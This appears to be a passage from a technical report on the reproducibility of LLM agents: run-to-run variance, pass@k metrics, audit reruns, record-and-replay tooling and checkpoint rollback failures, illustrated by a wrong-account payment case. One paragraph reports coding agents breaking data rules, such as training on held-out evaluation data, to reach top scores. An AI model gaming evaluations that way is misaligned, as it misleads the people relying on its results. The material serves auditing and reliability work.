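If every factor is 0.99, a 10-step run matches completely about 90% of the time, a 50-step run about 60% ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$), and a 200-step run about 13%.

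Each step starts from the state the previous one left, so treating the steps as independent, as people often do in this calculation, is a simplification. After one mismatch, the two runs contain different text, and further mismatches become much more likely. The formula is still valid if each factor is the probability that a step matches given that all earlier steps matched. However, using 0.99 for every step is unrealistic. Most steps in an invoice task leave little room for choice, while a choice between two account numbers may be close to a coin toss. If 49 steps always match and one matches half the time, the average is still 0.99, but the whole run matches only 50% of the time.

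A mismatch does not always change the outcome. An agent that reads the purchase order before the invoice can pay the same account as one that reads them in the opposite order. Mandl and colleagues therefore let paths vary within a bounded part of a process and apply a fixed check before anything downstream uses the result. They note that the check may have to come before irreversible actions, such as some payments.

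Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, isolated the model's contribution by using simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Across 1,140 runs of six models at temperature 1, 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps, which is less surprising given that even the hard tasks needed only three tool calls on average. The order of tools was more stable than their arguments, with average similarity scores of 0.87 and 0.69 out of 1. Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict failure, and much of it was in search phrases and date formats. In the Hallam case, the argument that matters is an account number, so any variation is serious.

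Longer runs seem to vary more. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The ten runs of a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions, depending on the model, and questions that took more steps produced more sequences. Length may not be the cause, because harder questions could lead to both more steps and more variation. In a smaller test at temperature zero, with five runs of each of 20 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0 distinct sequences and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. Short runs can therefore repeat exactly on some hosted models, even without a guarantee that they will.

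### Sixty thousand runs of one benchmark

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect on longer tasks. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests that check whether the agent's fix works. They combined three open-weight models, two scaffolds (the agent code around the model) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, producing 60,000 trajectories.

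The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of issues solved. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread for any pairing of model and scaffold. At that setting, Qwen3-32B with one scaffold solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the issues, depending on the run. So a developer who runs two versions of an agent once each and sees a two-point improvement cannot tell whether it is due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at typical levels of variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

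The trajectories usually split within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median first difference came at token 5 at the model's usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. In one pair of temperature-zero runs, Qwen3-32B had to modify a class in the web framework Django, and its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. It then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the issue. Showing that the wording caused the failure would require many continuations from each version.

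Two measures describe what this variation means for someone using the agent. Pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^$k$ is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If $c$ of a task's $m$ runs succeed, the estimates for that task are

$$A_k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B_k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

Averaging $A_k$ over all tasks gives pass@$k$, and averaging $B_k$ gives pass^$k$. The binomial coefficients count the ways to choose $k$ runs from those available. If an agent solves a task in seven runs out of ten, any five of the ten runs include a success, so the task contributes 100% to pass@5. Only 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so it contributes 8% to pass^5.

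DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of issues on a single attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, a gap of 37.4 points. The paper's introduction gives the largest gap between best and worst case as 24.9 points, but the results section shows that this figure is the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5. Devstral-2, a stronger model, had a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1% with the simpler scaffold. A programmer with good tests can keep whichever attempt works, so pass@5 may be the relevant figure. An accounts-payable agent sends real money on its first attempt and must be right every time, so pass^5 is closer to what the company needs.

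The variation is also uneven across issues. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each issue, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together, so the model must solve some issues nearly always and others almost never. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GLM-5.1, which passed 15 of 32 test scenarios in all five repetitions, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16.

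Average scores can be steadier with newer models. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix software with machine-checked proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the same 500 issues four times in each of seven settings. In each setting, the four scores fell within the margin of error of a single run. This is a lenient test, because that margin is several points wide with 500 tasks. Individual tasks can also succeed in one run and fail in another while the average stays stable. Some of the measured variation may come from grading. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), full reruns of two models gave standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points, while having an LLM grade the same trajectories three times gave 0.95 and 0.8.

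### When the verdict hides the action

A benchmark that reports only success or failure can miss differences in what an agent did. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the orders that agents placed in MedAgentBench, a simulated health-records system where agents request tests, medicines and referrals. The study ran 50 tasks five times on each of two small models at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total.

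The most variable combination was Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7. It placed an order in at least one of five runs on 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28 it changed the clinical content, such as the test requested, the value recorded or the dose. The benchmark failed all five runs on 22 of the 43 tasks, so the score did not show that those runs failed in different ways. None of the 43 tasks passed in every run.

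Some differences that look cosmetic would matter in practice. In some runs, the agent sent its order to a general web address instead of the specific one for that type of order. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent an identical order to both addresses on the actual records server, which accepted one and rejected the other. In the benchmark, the agent receives a success message either way. At temperature 0.05, the same Llama model varied its orders in 11 of 21 tasks. The two models were small and compressed to 4-bit numbers, so these rates are weak evidence about stronger systems.

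In Khatchadourian's financial study, Claude Sonnet 4 likewise repeated its decision on data-quality cases far more often than its sequence of tools. It repeated the sequence on 26% of those cases and used the same set of tools, ignoring order and repetition, on 56%. In a second task, about suspicious transactions, it repeated the sequence on 44% of cases but used the same set on all of them, so it varied only the order or number of its calls, which may be harmless. In the data-quality task it sometimes used different tools, so it may have seen different evidence or taken different actions.

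Agreement across all trials also depends on the number of trials. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three independent trials agree with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 73\%$, and eight agree with probability 43%. Khatchadourian ran hosted models three times and local models eight times, so the two groups' agreement rates are not directly comparable. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid this problem with a second measure, the share of *pairs* of runs that differ. This share was 78% for Llama at the higher temperature.

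The financial study has two versions. The figures here come from the current full paper, which analyses 2,957 runs in 12 configurations. The Khatchadourian workshop abstract covers 74 configurations, reports a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and support from evidence, and states that the largest models need 3.7 times as many validation samples. The current paper omits the correlation and the sample-size rule, which it calls unvalidated. It also drops one of the original three tasks because of inconsistent totals and labels.

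### What reruns tell an auditor

Suppose the Hallam auditor restores the original emails and notes, replaces the bank with a dummy and reruns the task $n$ times. If the agent picks the wrong account with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, 100 reruns have about a 63% chance of showing it at least once. If all $n$ reruns are clean, the auditor can still estimate an upper bound on the fault rate $p$. At 95% confidence, the bound is the value of $p$ at which $n$ clean reruns would have a 5% probability, which is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$.

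| Reruns | Chance of seeing a 1% fault | Upper bound on the rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 0.1% |

Even 300 clean reruns give only modest reassurance to a company that makes 1,000 similar payments a month, because the error rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean nearly ten wrong payments a month. The clean reruns also don't cast doubt on the original error, since a fault with a 0.5% rate still happens sometimes. The auditor should leave the original run out of the count because the company selected it for having gone wrong.

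In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three programming agents improve a model that predicts flight delays, running each agent 52 times with each of two language models. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation. One combination of agent and language model did so in five of its 52 runs. At that rate, three trial runs would all be clean about 74% of the time. Two other combinations had no violations, but 52 clean runs only put the rate below 5.6%. The rule-breaking runs included the seven highest scores in the study, so a user who kept the best-scoring result without inspecting it would probably have kept one that broke the rules.

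The calculation makes several assumptions, the first of which is that the reruns are independent. Mehta supports this in his experiment by using fresh random seeds and tools that keep no state. If the Hallam auditor's dummy bank keeps a record of the first payment, the agent may find the invoice already paid on the second rerun and stop, and the auditor would wrongly count that rerun as clean. Memory kept between runs creates the same problem. Reusing a fixed seed on a deterministic server also breaks independence, because every run repeats the same draw and three hundred runs give only one observation.

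The rate must also stay constant. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent versions and model names, but they point out that a provider can change the software, load and routing behind a hosted model at any time. Reruns in June may therefore test a different system from the one that paid Hallam. Finally, the auditor needs a check that catches every instance of the fault, and must set the number of reruns in advance and report all of them, including those that crashed.

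### Consistent errors and nearby inputs

An agent can give the same wrong answer every time. In Khatchadourian's study, Granite 3.3 had perfect agreement on the suspicious-transaction cases, but it was a text-only baseline and called no tools. Mehta found that 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where its ten runs followed at most two distinct paths. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points for any of the four models, because repeating a run doesn't help when the agent makes the same mistake each time.

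A repeatable answer to one prompt is also weak evidence of how an agent will answer similar prompts. On a deterministic server, the Hallam agent might choose 4471 every time it reads the original emails and 9026 every time it reads them with a polite closing line added.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested sensitivity to such changes on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times unchanged, at temperature zero where the model supported it, and found that agents often failed to repeat their successes. They then reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, and the newest generally did only modestly better. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random. Together, these results suggest that an agent that recovers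 from a bank timeout may still fail when an email is worded differently.

For the Hallam audit, this means rerunning the task with the exact original inputs and also with reworded emails, reordered messages and other plausible dates. The error rate applies to that mix of variations, so the auditor has to report the mix along with the rate.

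## Recording a run and replaying it

Replaying the Hallam run, rather than rerunning it, requires a recording made during the original run. The recorder saves the inputs that the agent's code does not determine, such as model replies, tool results and the time. Each point where the code receives such an input is called a boundary. If the code receives the same inputs at every boundary, it takes the same steps again, so the model does not need to be deterministic.

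To put this in terms of the step formula, let $r_k$ be everything the agent's code receives from outside at step $k$, including the model's reply, and let $g$ be the code without the model. Then

$$s_{k+1} = g(s_k, r_k)$$

The chance factors $\varepsilon_k$ no longer appear because the reply is now part of $r_k$. If a replay starts from the original $s_0$ and supplies the recorded $r_0$, it reaches the original $s_1$. Supplying $r_1$ then gives $s_2$, and so on to the end of the run. The argument requires $g$ to be deterministic and the recording to be complete. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proves a similar theorem for its own system, but the guarantee doesn't cover varying inputs that the recorder missed. The paper also notes that a faithful replay is consistent with the recorded conditions, which may no longer resemble the outside world.

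### Debuggers and workflow engines

Programmers used this method on ordinary software long before LLM agents. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones et al., 2017) describes rr, a debugger that began as a Mozilla project for finding bugs in Firefox. rr records at the boundary between the program and the operating system. It saves the results of system calls, such as the contents of a file the program reads, and the exact moments at which outside events interrupt the program. During replay, it writes the saved results into the program's memory instead of opening files, and the processor recomputes everything in between. Two threads racing to change the same memory would also make runs vary, so rr runs only one thread at a time. It slowed important workloads with little parallelism by less than a factor of two. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this approach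 to agents. It treats the model call as the one input that nobody can make deterministic and saves its output.

Durable workflow engines use replay to recover from crashes. A developer writes a long process as normal code, and the engine saves the result of every outside call. In Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK*, when a machine fails halfway, another runs the code from the top, and the engine matches each command against the saved history and returns the stored result. Once the history runs out, calls are made live again. According to Temporal (2025), OpenAI's Codex web agent runs on its engine, so at least one widely used agent already keeps such a record.

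The same walkthrough shows how a random number can break a replay. A reporting program draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first run it draws 84 and starts a timer. In the replay it draws 14 and goes straight to the report, but the next entry in the history is a timer, so the replay cannot continue. AWS's *Determinism during replay* gives the example of a program that generates a transaction number outside a recorded step. The program gets a new number on replay and may charge the customer twice.

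Vanlightly (2025) separates two requirements that developers often confuse. The control flow must be deterministic, and the side effects must be safe to repeat. If a crash comes after the bank has paid Hallam but before the engine has saved the bank's response, the engine will make the call again. If the agent saved a transaction number before the first call and sends it with each request, the bank can recognise the second request as a duplicate.

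### The algorithm

In an agent, one function can handle every boundary. In outline:

```
cross(name, request):
    position = position + 1
    key = hash(name, normalise(request))

    if recording:
        answer = make the live call      # the answer may be an error
        save position, key and answer
        return answer

    if replaying:
        entry = saved entry at this position
        if there is no entry, or its key differs:
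            stop and report the mismatch
        return the saved answer

when a replay ends:
    if any saved entries are unused, report a mismatch
```

Normalising removes details that change from run to run without affecting the answer. For example, OpenAI attaches a random ID to every tool call, and the agent's code sends these IDs back with the next request. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) explains that these IDs would break replay, so Docker's agent program normalises them before looking for a match. Normalising too much is worse than normalising too little. According to the documentation of OGX, a software project that tests against recorded model replies, ignoring whitespace or rounding numbers can return the wrong saved answer without anyone noticing. A recorder that masked account numbers before matching would treat a payment to 4471 and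 a payment to 9026 as the same request.

A call's position matters when an agent makes the same request twice. For example, an agent might check the status of a payment and get "pending", then check again and get "paid". Both requests have the same hash, so a lookup by hash alone could return the same answer both times. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of agents, checks each call's position as well as its normalised content.

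### Where to put the recorder

A network proxy can record an agent without any change to the agent's code. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a proxy that sits between the agent and the internet and saves each request and response. Because this traffic is encrypted, the agent's machine must trust a certificate from this kind of proxy. During replay, agrepl answers requests from the recording and blocks all outbound connections. According to Taiwrash's *agrepl* repository, the tool works with programs in any language because it needs only their network traffic.

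A proxy can't record inputs that never cross the network. Chawla and Koul, two engineers at Microsoft, make this objection in their talk *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026), citing local document search, tools inside the program and access to memory. The objection applies to the Hallam agent if it keeps its notes in a local database. A proxy would save the prompt sent to the model, which contains the notes, but not the database read that supplied them. In a replay a month later, the code would read the current notes and build a different prompt, and the recording would contain no response to it.

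*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records at the level of functions instead. A developer adds a one-line annotation to each function that calls the model, calls a tool or decides what runs next. Each time one of these functions runs, Chronicle saves an "envelope" containing the function's input, output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. This also works for local operations, as long as every one of them is annotated. Chronicle identifies envelopes by name and count, so during replay the third call to the model gets the third recorded reply.

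In a third design, the recording determines the agent's working state. ActiveGraph, the system behind *The Log is the Agent*, computes the state by applying all logged events in order, and the agent's code can change the state only by adding an event. *L3M* (2026) uses a similar design in which only one process may write to the log. To resume, rewind or branch a session, the system applies the events from the start of the log up to a chosen point. *ESAA* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. In the larger of its two case studies, four agents worked at the same time and produced 86 events, from which the system rebuilt a state with the same hash.

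Existing agents would need substantial rewriting to work this way. ActiveGraph also requires its functions to get the time, new IDs and random numbers from events or from the runtime. A violation becomes apparent only when a replay or a branch fails.

### Strict and permissive replay

A strict replay stops when a request has no match in the recording, while a permissive one continues. In ActiveGraph's strict mode, the agent's functions run again and the runtime compares each new event with the recorded one. The permissive mode, which is the default for loading a run, re-emits the recorded events and makes a new model call where someone has edited a prompt.

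*NovaFabric* stops at a mismatch by default, and it counts an unused recorded answer as a mismatch. This catches code that has stopped making a call, such as a new version that skips the purchase order. Without this check, the omission could go unnoticed, because every request the new version did make could still match a recorded answer. In permissive mode, NovaFabric warns, logs the mismatch and continues. If the agent calls the model through an interface NovaFabric does not support, the request goes to the real provider.

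Continuing a payment agent's replay after a mismatch could cost money. When NovaFabric cannot answer a tool call from the recording, it classifies the call by what it might change and makes it live only if the operator has permitted that class. Read-only lookups and calls with outside effects need separate permissions. NovaFabric reports network connections during replay but does not block them, so agrepl's complete isolation is safer for a payment agent. An auditor should start with a strict replay, because a permissive one can mix recorded and new answers, and its result is hard to interpret without a list of which answers are new.

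Products also use "replay" for different operations. In LangChain's LangGraph framework, it means a rollback, in which the run resumes from a checkpoint and makes new calls to the model and outside services. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine for routine tasks that repeats the recorded tool calls live, with updated dates and values, without calling the model. Replaying the Hallam recording this way would send another €18,400.

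### The Hallam payment in full replay

Suppose the company had a recorder running on the Tuesday, and that it saved these calls:

| Call | Request | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Current time | Tuesday, 09:14 |
| Notes | Entries about Hallam Paper | Two notes |
| Model, first call | Task and notes | Search the mailbox for "Hallam" |
| Mailbox | "Hallam" | Six emails |
| Model, second call | The above and the emails | Fetch the purchase order |
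| Orders | Hallam's order number | Order for €18,400 |
| Model, third call | The above and the order | Pay €18,400 to the account ending in 9026 |
| Bank | That payment | Accepted |
| Model, fourth call | The above and the bank's answer | "Invoice paid" |

In full replay, every answer comes from the recording. The table alone shows that the model output 9026 and that the bank received the same number. The auditor can search the third request for 9026 to find which emails or notes contained it. This narrows the possible sources but does not prove which text led the model to choose the number.

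Replay also shows what the code did between the calls. The auditor can pause the code just after the third model reply and step through it line by line. Suppose the code runs an approval check there that compares the supplier's name and the amount with the purchase order, but not the account number. The auditor can see this omission in the replay even if no log recorded which fields the check compared.

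Replaying a run shows what happened once, not what the model would do next time, which also limits its use for testing prompts. Docker suggests recording one session with an expensive model and then trying new agent configurations against the recording. If a new configuration changes the instructions, the replay still returns the model's reply to the old ones, so a successful replay is no evidence that the new prompt works.

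### Testing a repair with cut-point replay

The company now changes the payment tool to compare each account number with a list of approved accounts. Rerunning the task is a poor test of the repair, because the model may choose 4471 this time, and then the new check would not be tested on the wrong number. Full replay doesn't test the repair either, because it returns the bank's recorded acceptance without running the new code.

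Chawla and Koul's answer is cut-point replay, in which some calls get their recorded answers and the rest run live with new code. For the Hallam payment, the test would go as follows:

1. Supply the recorded answers up to and including the third model reply, so that the code again receives a request to pay 9026.
2. Run the repaired payment tool live, with a dummy bank and a fixed copy of the approved list that gives Hallam's account as 4471.
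3. Check that the tool refused the payment and that the dummy bank received nothing.
4. Repeat the test with the old tool and confirm that it fails.

The company has to supply the approved list, because the old code never read it and the recording does not contain it. The dummy bank is essential because calling a live tool has its usual effects, even during a replay.

The fourth model call should also run live, or the test should end before it. Chronicle matches calls by name and count, so if the fourth call were replayed, it would return the recorded reply "Invoice paid" just after the tool had rejected the payment.

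Chawla and Koul demonstrate the method on a stock-trading agent. A user asks to sell $1,000 of stock at $190 a share, but the model enters 1,000 in the share-quantity field, and the agent sells 1,000 shares for $190,000. In the cut-point test, the first model reply comes from the recording, while the repaired order tool and the second model call run live, and the tool blocks the order.

A recording tests only one input. A payment tool that refused every payment would also pass the Hallam test, so the company needs at least one more recording, in which a correct payment to 4471 must still go through.

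### Results for Chronicle and agrepl

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents they built themselves, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call. In one, someone replaces the account used for a payout. The others involve a refund, an invoice in the wrong currency, a stock order, an email to too many people and a deleted file. In all six, the faulty tool failed the cut-point test, while the repaired tool and a version with a harmless edit passed.

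A baseline returned the recorded answer at every boundary, including the tool under test. It failed all three versions of every tool because it always returned the original unsafe result.

The same two people wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests, so a perfect score on six cases is not surprising. They also ran a mutation study, a standard way to check whether tests detect faults. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and counted how many changed a test's verdict. The cut-point tests detected 51 of these changes and the baseline detected none.

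No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the 141 missed mutants, because the recorded input either never reached the altered code or led to the same decision anyway. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label, but still blocked the action. The tests therefore caught 51 of the 82 mutants that changed anything on the recorded input, including every mutant that let the recorded unsafe action through. The baseline caught none because, by design, it never runs the tool. That result shows why the code under test has to be live, but it doesn't measure how Chronicle compares with a carefully written conventional test.

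Chronicle also replayed its recordings in full 20 times without divergence. Its benchmark uses deterministic stand-ins instead of a real language model, so rerunning the agents without a recording would presumably have given identical results too. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that the experiment validates the replay mechanism but doesn't test reproduction with a live, varying provider. They did use a real model to measure how much time recording adds. Saving a call took about 23 microseconds, undetectable next to the roughly three seconds a small local model took for each reply.

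Mudasiru reports 250 replays across five workloads, with a perfect fidelity score of 1.0 and a median time per step that was 98.3% lower. Both results follow partly from the method, because when every model reply comes from the recording, the replies are bound to match, and looking one up is bound to be faster than generating it. The perfect score does show that every request had a matching reply in the recording and that nothing outside the recording disturbed those runs. Replaying one recording fifty times adds little further evidence, because it mostly repeats the same test. The variety of the agents matters more, especially whether any of them read the clock, kept local notes or made several calls at once.

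### What a recording can miss

A replay can differ from the original run if any boundary is left unrecorded. In Chronicle, a call that nobody marked runs live during the replay, and no check detects it. AWS lists inputs that programmers tend to overlook, including feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), environment variables and settings fetched from a remote store. It also describes a subtler problem with functions that change data elsewhere in the program. Suppose the payment function returns the bank's answer and also adds the invoice to a list of paid invoices kept outside the function. During replay the recorder supplies the answer without running the function, so the list stays empty and later code behaves differently. The function should return the invoice number and let the surrounding code update the list. A replay can also differ if the recording omits part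 of the starting state, such as the position of a random-number generator.

**Order and parallel calls.** Chronicle counts the calls at each boundary separately, so it does not detect a change of order that leaves the counts the same. If a new version of the agent's code paid first and fetched the purchase order afterwards, both calls would still find their recorded answers. Chawla and Koul say that a running fingerprint of the sequence would fix this with little overhead, but the version they tested does not have one. A recorder that requires the exact order has trouble with parallel calls, because two harmless lookups may finish in a different order during replay. Chronicle does not capture parallel tool calls. One solution is to save the order in which the answers arrived and deliver them in the same order during replay. L3M's single writer already puts all arriving results into one sequence.

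**Streaming and errors.** Providers often send a reply piece by piece, but Chronicle stores only the assembled text. This is enough to replay code that waits for the whole reply, but not a run in which the code acted on part of a reply before the connection dropped. Chronicle also cannot yet reproduce an error recorded at a boundary, so it cannot replay an incident in which the bank timed out and the agent paid twice. *NovaFabric* can replay recorded errors from the model provider's software library. It handles streamed replies through the main OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces but rejects several others.

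**Secrets.** A recording of the Hallam run contains supplier emails and bank details. Docker removes login credentials from request headers and says the resulting files are safe to store alongside a project's code. That protects the company's API key, but the prompts and replies remain in the file. NovaFabric scans for secrets by pattern, but according to its documentation, the scanner misses passwords, some access tokens and personal data in general. A recorder could keep only hashes of sensitive results, but a replay could not then return those results. NovaFabric's default settings already make some tool results unavailable for replay, so a company has to choose fuller recording before an incident. Anyone who can edit a recording can change what its replay shows, unless the recorder makes tampering detectable.

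**Storage.** Chronicle's envelopes were at most 1.44 kilobytes each, but its test agents exchange very short messages. If an agent resends its whole history at every step, as Codex does, and each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the requests total about 10 million tokens. At 3.5 characters per token, that is some 35 megabytes, of which only 0.7 megabytes is distinct text. A recorder can avoid most of this by saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards. Temporal recommends a related method for large items, which is to store them outside the event history. Long recordings also take time to replay. ActiveGraph does not yet have checkpoints, so loading a run of a million events means replaying all of them.

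## State that replays and checkpoints fail to restore

Hidden state is anything that affects an agent's later behaviour but is absent from the recording or checkpoint, such as a list of open logins. Even a recording that holds every answer from the original run can miss it. In a replay, hidden state can make two different runs look identical. It is more dangerous in a rollback, because the agent continues live from the checkpoint and any payment it makes is real.

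### How much of the run has to match

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) tests how closely replays reproduce old runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for messaging, music, payments and other purposes, each with its own database. The agent acts by writing Python code that calls the apps, and a grader checks the result. Liu and Lu took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and reran the recorded code without calling the model.

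They used two settings. The first followed the declared configuration, which started the random generator from seed 123. The second also reset the generator to that seed before every step. A strict match required the same printed output, the same database changes and the same verdict from the grader, in two separate attempts. The number of matches depended on what they compared:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
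|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| The same, ignoring the wording of error messages | 42 | 70 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One replay never finished, so no row reaches 71.

Under the strict test, resetting the generator added 26 matches, but most of that gap came from printed text. In 25 of the replays with the declared settings, the first difference was in text about when a login token expires. Liu and Lu let these replays continue, and 24 ended with the recorded database changes and verdict. Another four printed the right output and would have passed a comparison of verdicts alone, but they left different rows in the phone app's database, including different password-reset codes.

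Ignoring an expiry time is safe when recorded code runs regardless of what it prints, but a live agent reads that text and may act on it, so a looser comparison is not always better. The result also depends on when the databases are exported. When Liu and Lu exported them after the grader had run instead of before, strict matches fell from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58. The replayed data were intact, but the grader had redirected the export to a different database.

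### Equal states that behave differently

One AppWorld run with 65 steps and 20 logins passed the strict test under both settings and ended with identical database rows. But the random generators were at different positions, and the agent's code held different login tokens. Liu and Lu then made one more call from each restored state, requesting a password-reset code for the same email address. Both calls returned the same success message but wrote different codes to the database. When Liu and Lu gave both generators the same seed just before the call, the rows matched, although the tokens still differed. Either code would have been valid, so this difference is harmless in itself.

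In a second test on the same run, the 20 logins produced 20 different tokens with the declared settings, but resetting the generator before each step made repeated logins return the same token. Liu and Lu added code that logged out with the latest token and then used the first one to change a playlist. This worked with the declared settings, but with the resets the app refused the change because logging out had also disabled the first token. AppWorld keeps its list of disabled tokens in memory, outside the databases that the strict test compares.

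Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, isolated the effect of the random number generator. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark where tool calls fail at random, then restored each snapshot and continued with a fixed script instead of a model, so the model could not cause any differences. The restored snapshots matched the originals byte for byte. But even with the same seed as the live run, the continuation differed from the live one in 9 of 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed.

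The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not the run's position in it. If the live run has used 30 numbers, its next tool call depends on the 31st, while the restored copy starts again from the first. Five copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases because they all started from the same wrong position. Comparing the copies with each other therefore missed the fault. Only a comparison with the live run, or with a state rebuilt by replaying from the start, exposed it. Saving the generator's position with the snapshot removed every difference. The final grade did not change in any condition because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded.

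A restore can also have no effect. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, the program kept using the databases it had cached in memory and raised no error. They noticed only because they compared hashes after the restore.

Anyone who reports that a replay matched should therefore say what they compared and at what point in the run. For example, a second auditor can check the claim that the replay sent the same requests to the bank and that the orders database held the same rows just before the payment. How much has to match depends on what the replay will be used for. Matching requests and answers are enough to step through what the Hallam agent did. Running new code from a restored state also requires everything that code might read to be correct, including login sessions, the clock and the random number generator's position.

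### What a checkpoint covers

Agent systems save checkpoints so that a crash near the end of a long task does not force the agent to start again. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 such systems and tested five of them, which save three different kinds of state:

- **Framework checkpoints**, in LangGraph and CrewAI, contain what the agent's framework manages, such as the conversation, intermediate results and the position in the workflow. They leave out the files the agent is working on.
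- **Workspace checkpoints**, in Hermes and Cline, contain project files. Hermes restores the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, and it skips files larger than 10 megabytes. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.
- **Virtual-machine checkpoints**, in E2B, contain the whole disk and memory of the machine on which the agent works, including running programs.

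None of these includes the outside world, such as a bank, a mail server or another company's database. After a rollback, the agent continues from a mixture that Wu and colleagues describe with a formula, which in simplified notation is

$$\hat{X} = \big(S_K(t_c),\; R,\; W(t_r)\big)$$

Here $S_K(t_c)$ is the saved state as of the checkpoint time, $t_c$. $R$ is internal state that the checkpoint omits, in whatever version survives. $W(t_r)$ is the outside world at the rollback time, $t_r$. A bigger checkpoint moves items from $R$ into $S_K$ but leaves $W$ unchanged.

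If the Hallam agent ran on LangGraph, a rollback would restore its conversation and its list of pending payments. It would not change the notes in the agent's separate memory store, including any that an attacker had planted, or reverse payments the bank had already made.

### Five ways a rollback can go wrong

Wu and colleagues identify five failure modes, none of which requires a damaged checkpoint:

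1. **Missing internal state.** An agent checks a configuration file and records that it is valid. After a crash, the framework restores that record, but the file comes back in its original, unchecked form.
2. **Parts from different moments.** An agent repairs a security flaw and its tests pass. The rollback restores the conversation from after the tests and the file from before the repair, so the agent submits the flawed file as tested.
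3. **A changed outside world.** A checkpoint contains a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, and the restored agent sends that person the next document.
4. **A different outcome on repetition.** An agent runs a random selection of tests and finds a defect, but crashes before saving the result. After the rollback it draws a different selection, which misses the defect, and releases the program.
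5. **An unrecorded outside effect.** An agent asks a cloud provider for a new access key and crashes before saving the key's name. After the rollback it requests another, and the first key remains active without anyone keeping track of it.

To measure how often these failures occur, the researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each execution. The table gives the number of executions per system in which they confirmed each failure by performing a rollback.

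| Failure mode | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 67.2% |
| Parts from different moments | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 11.4% |
| Different outcome on repetition | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded outside effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |

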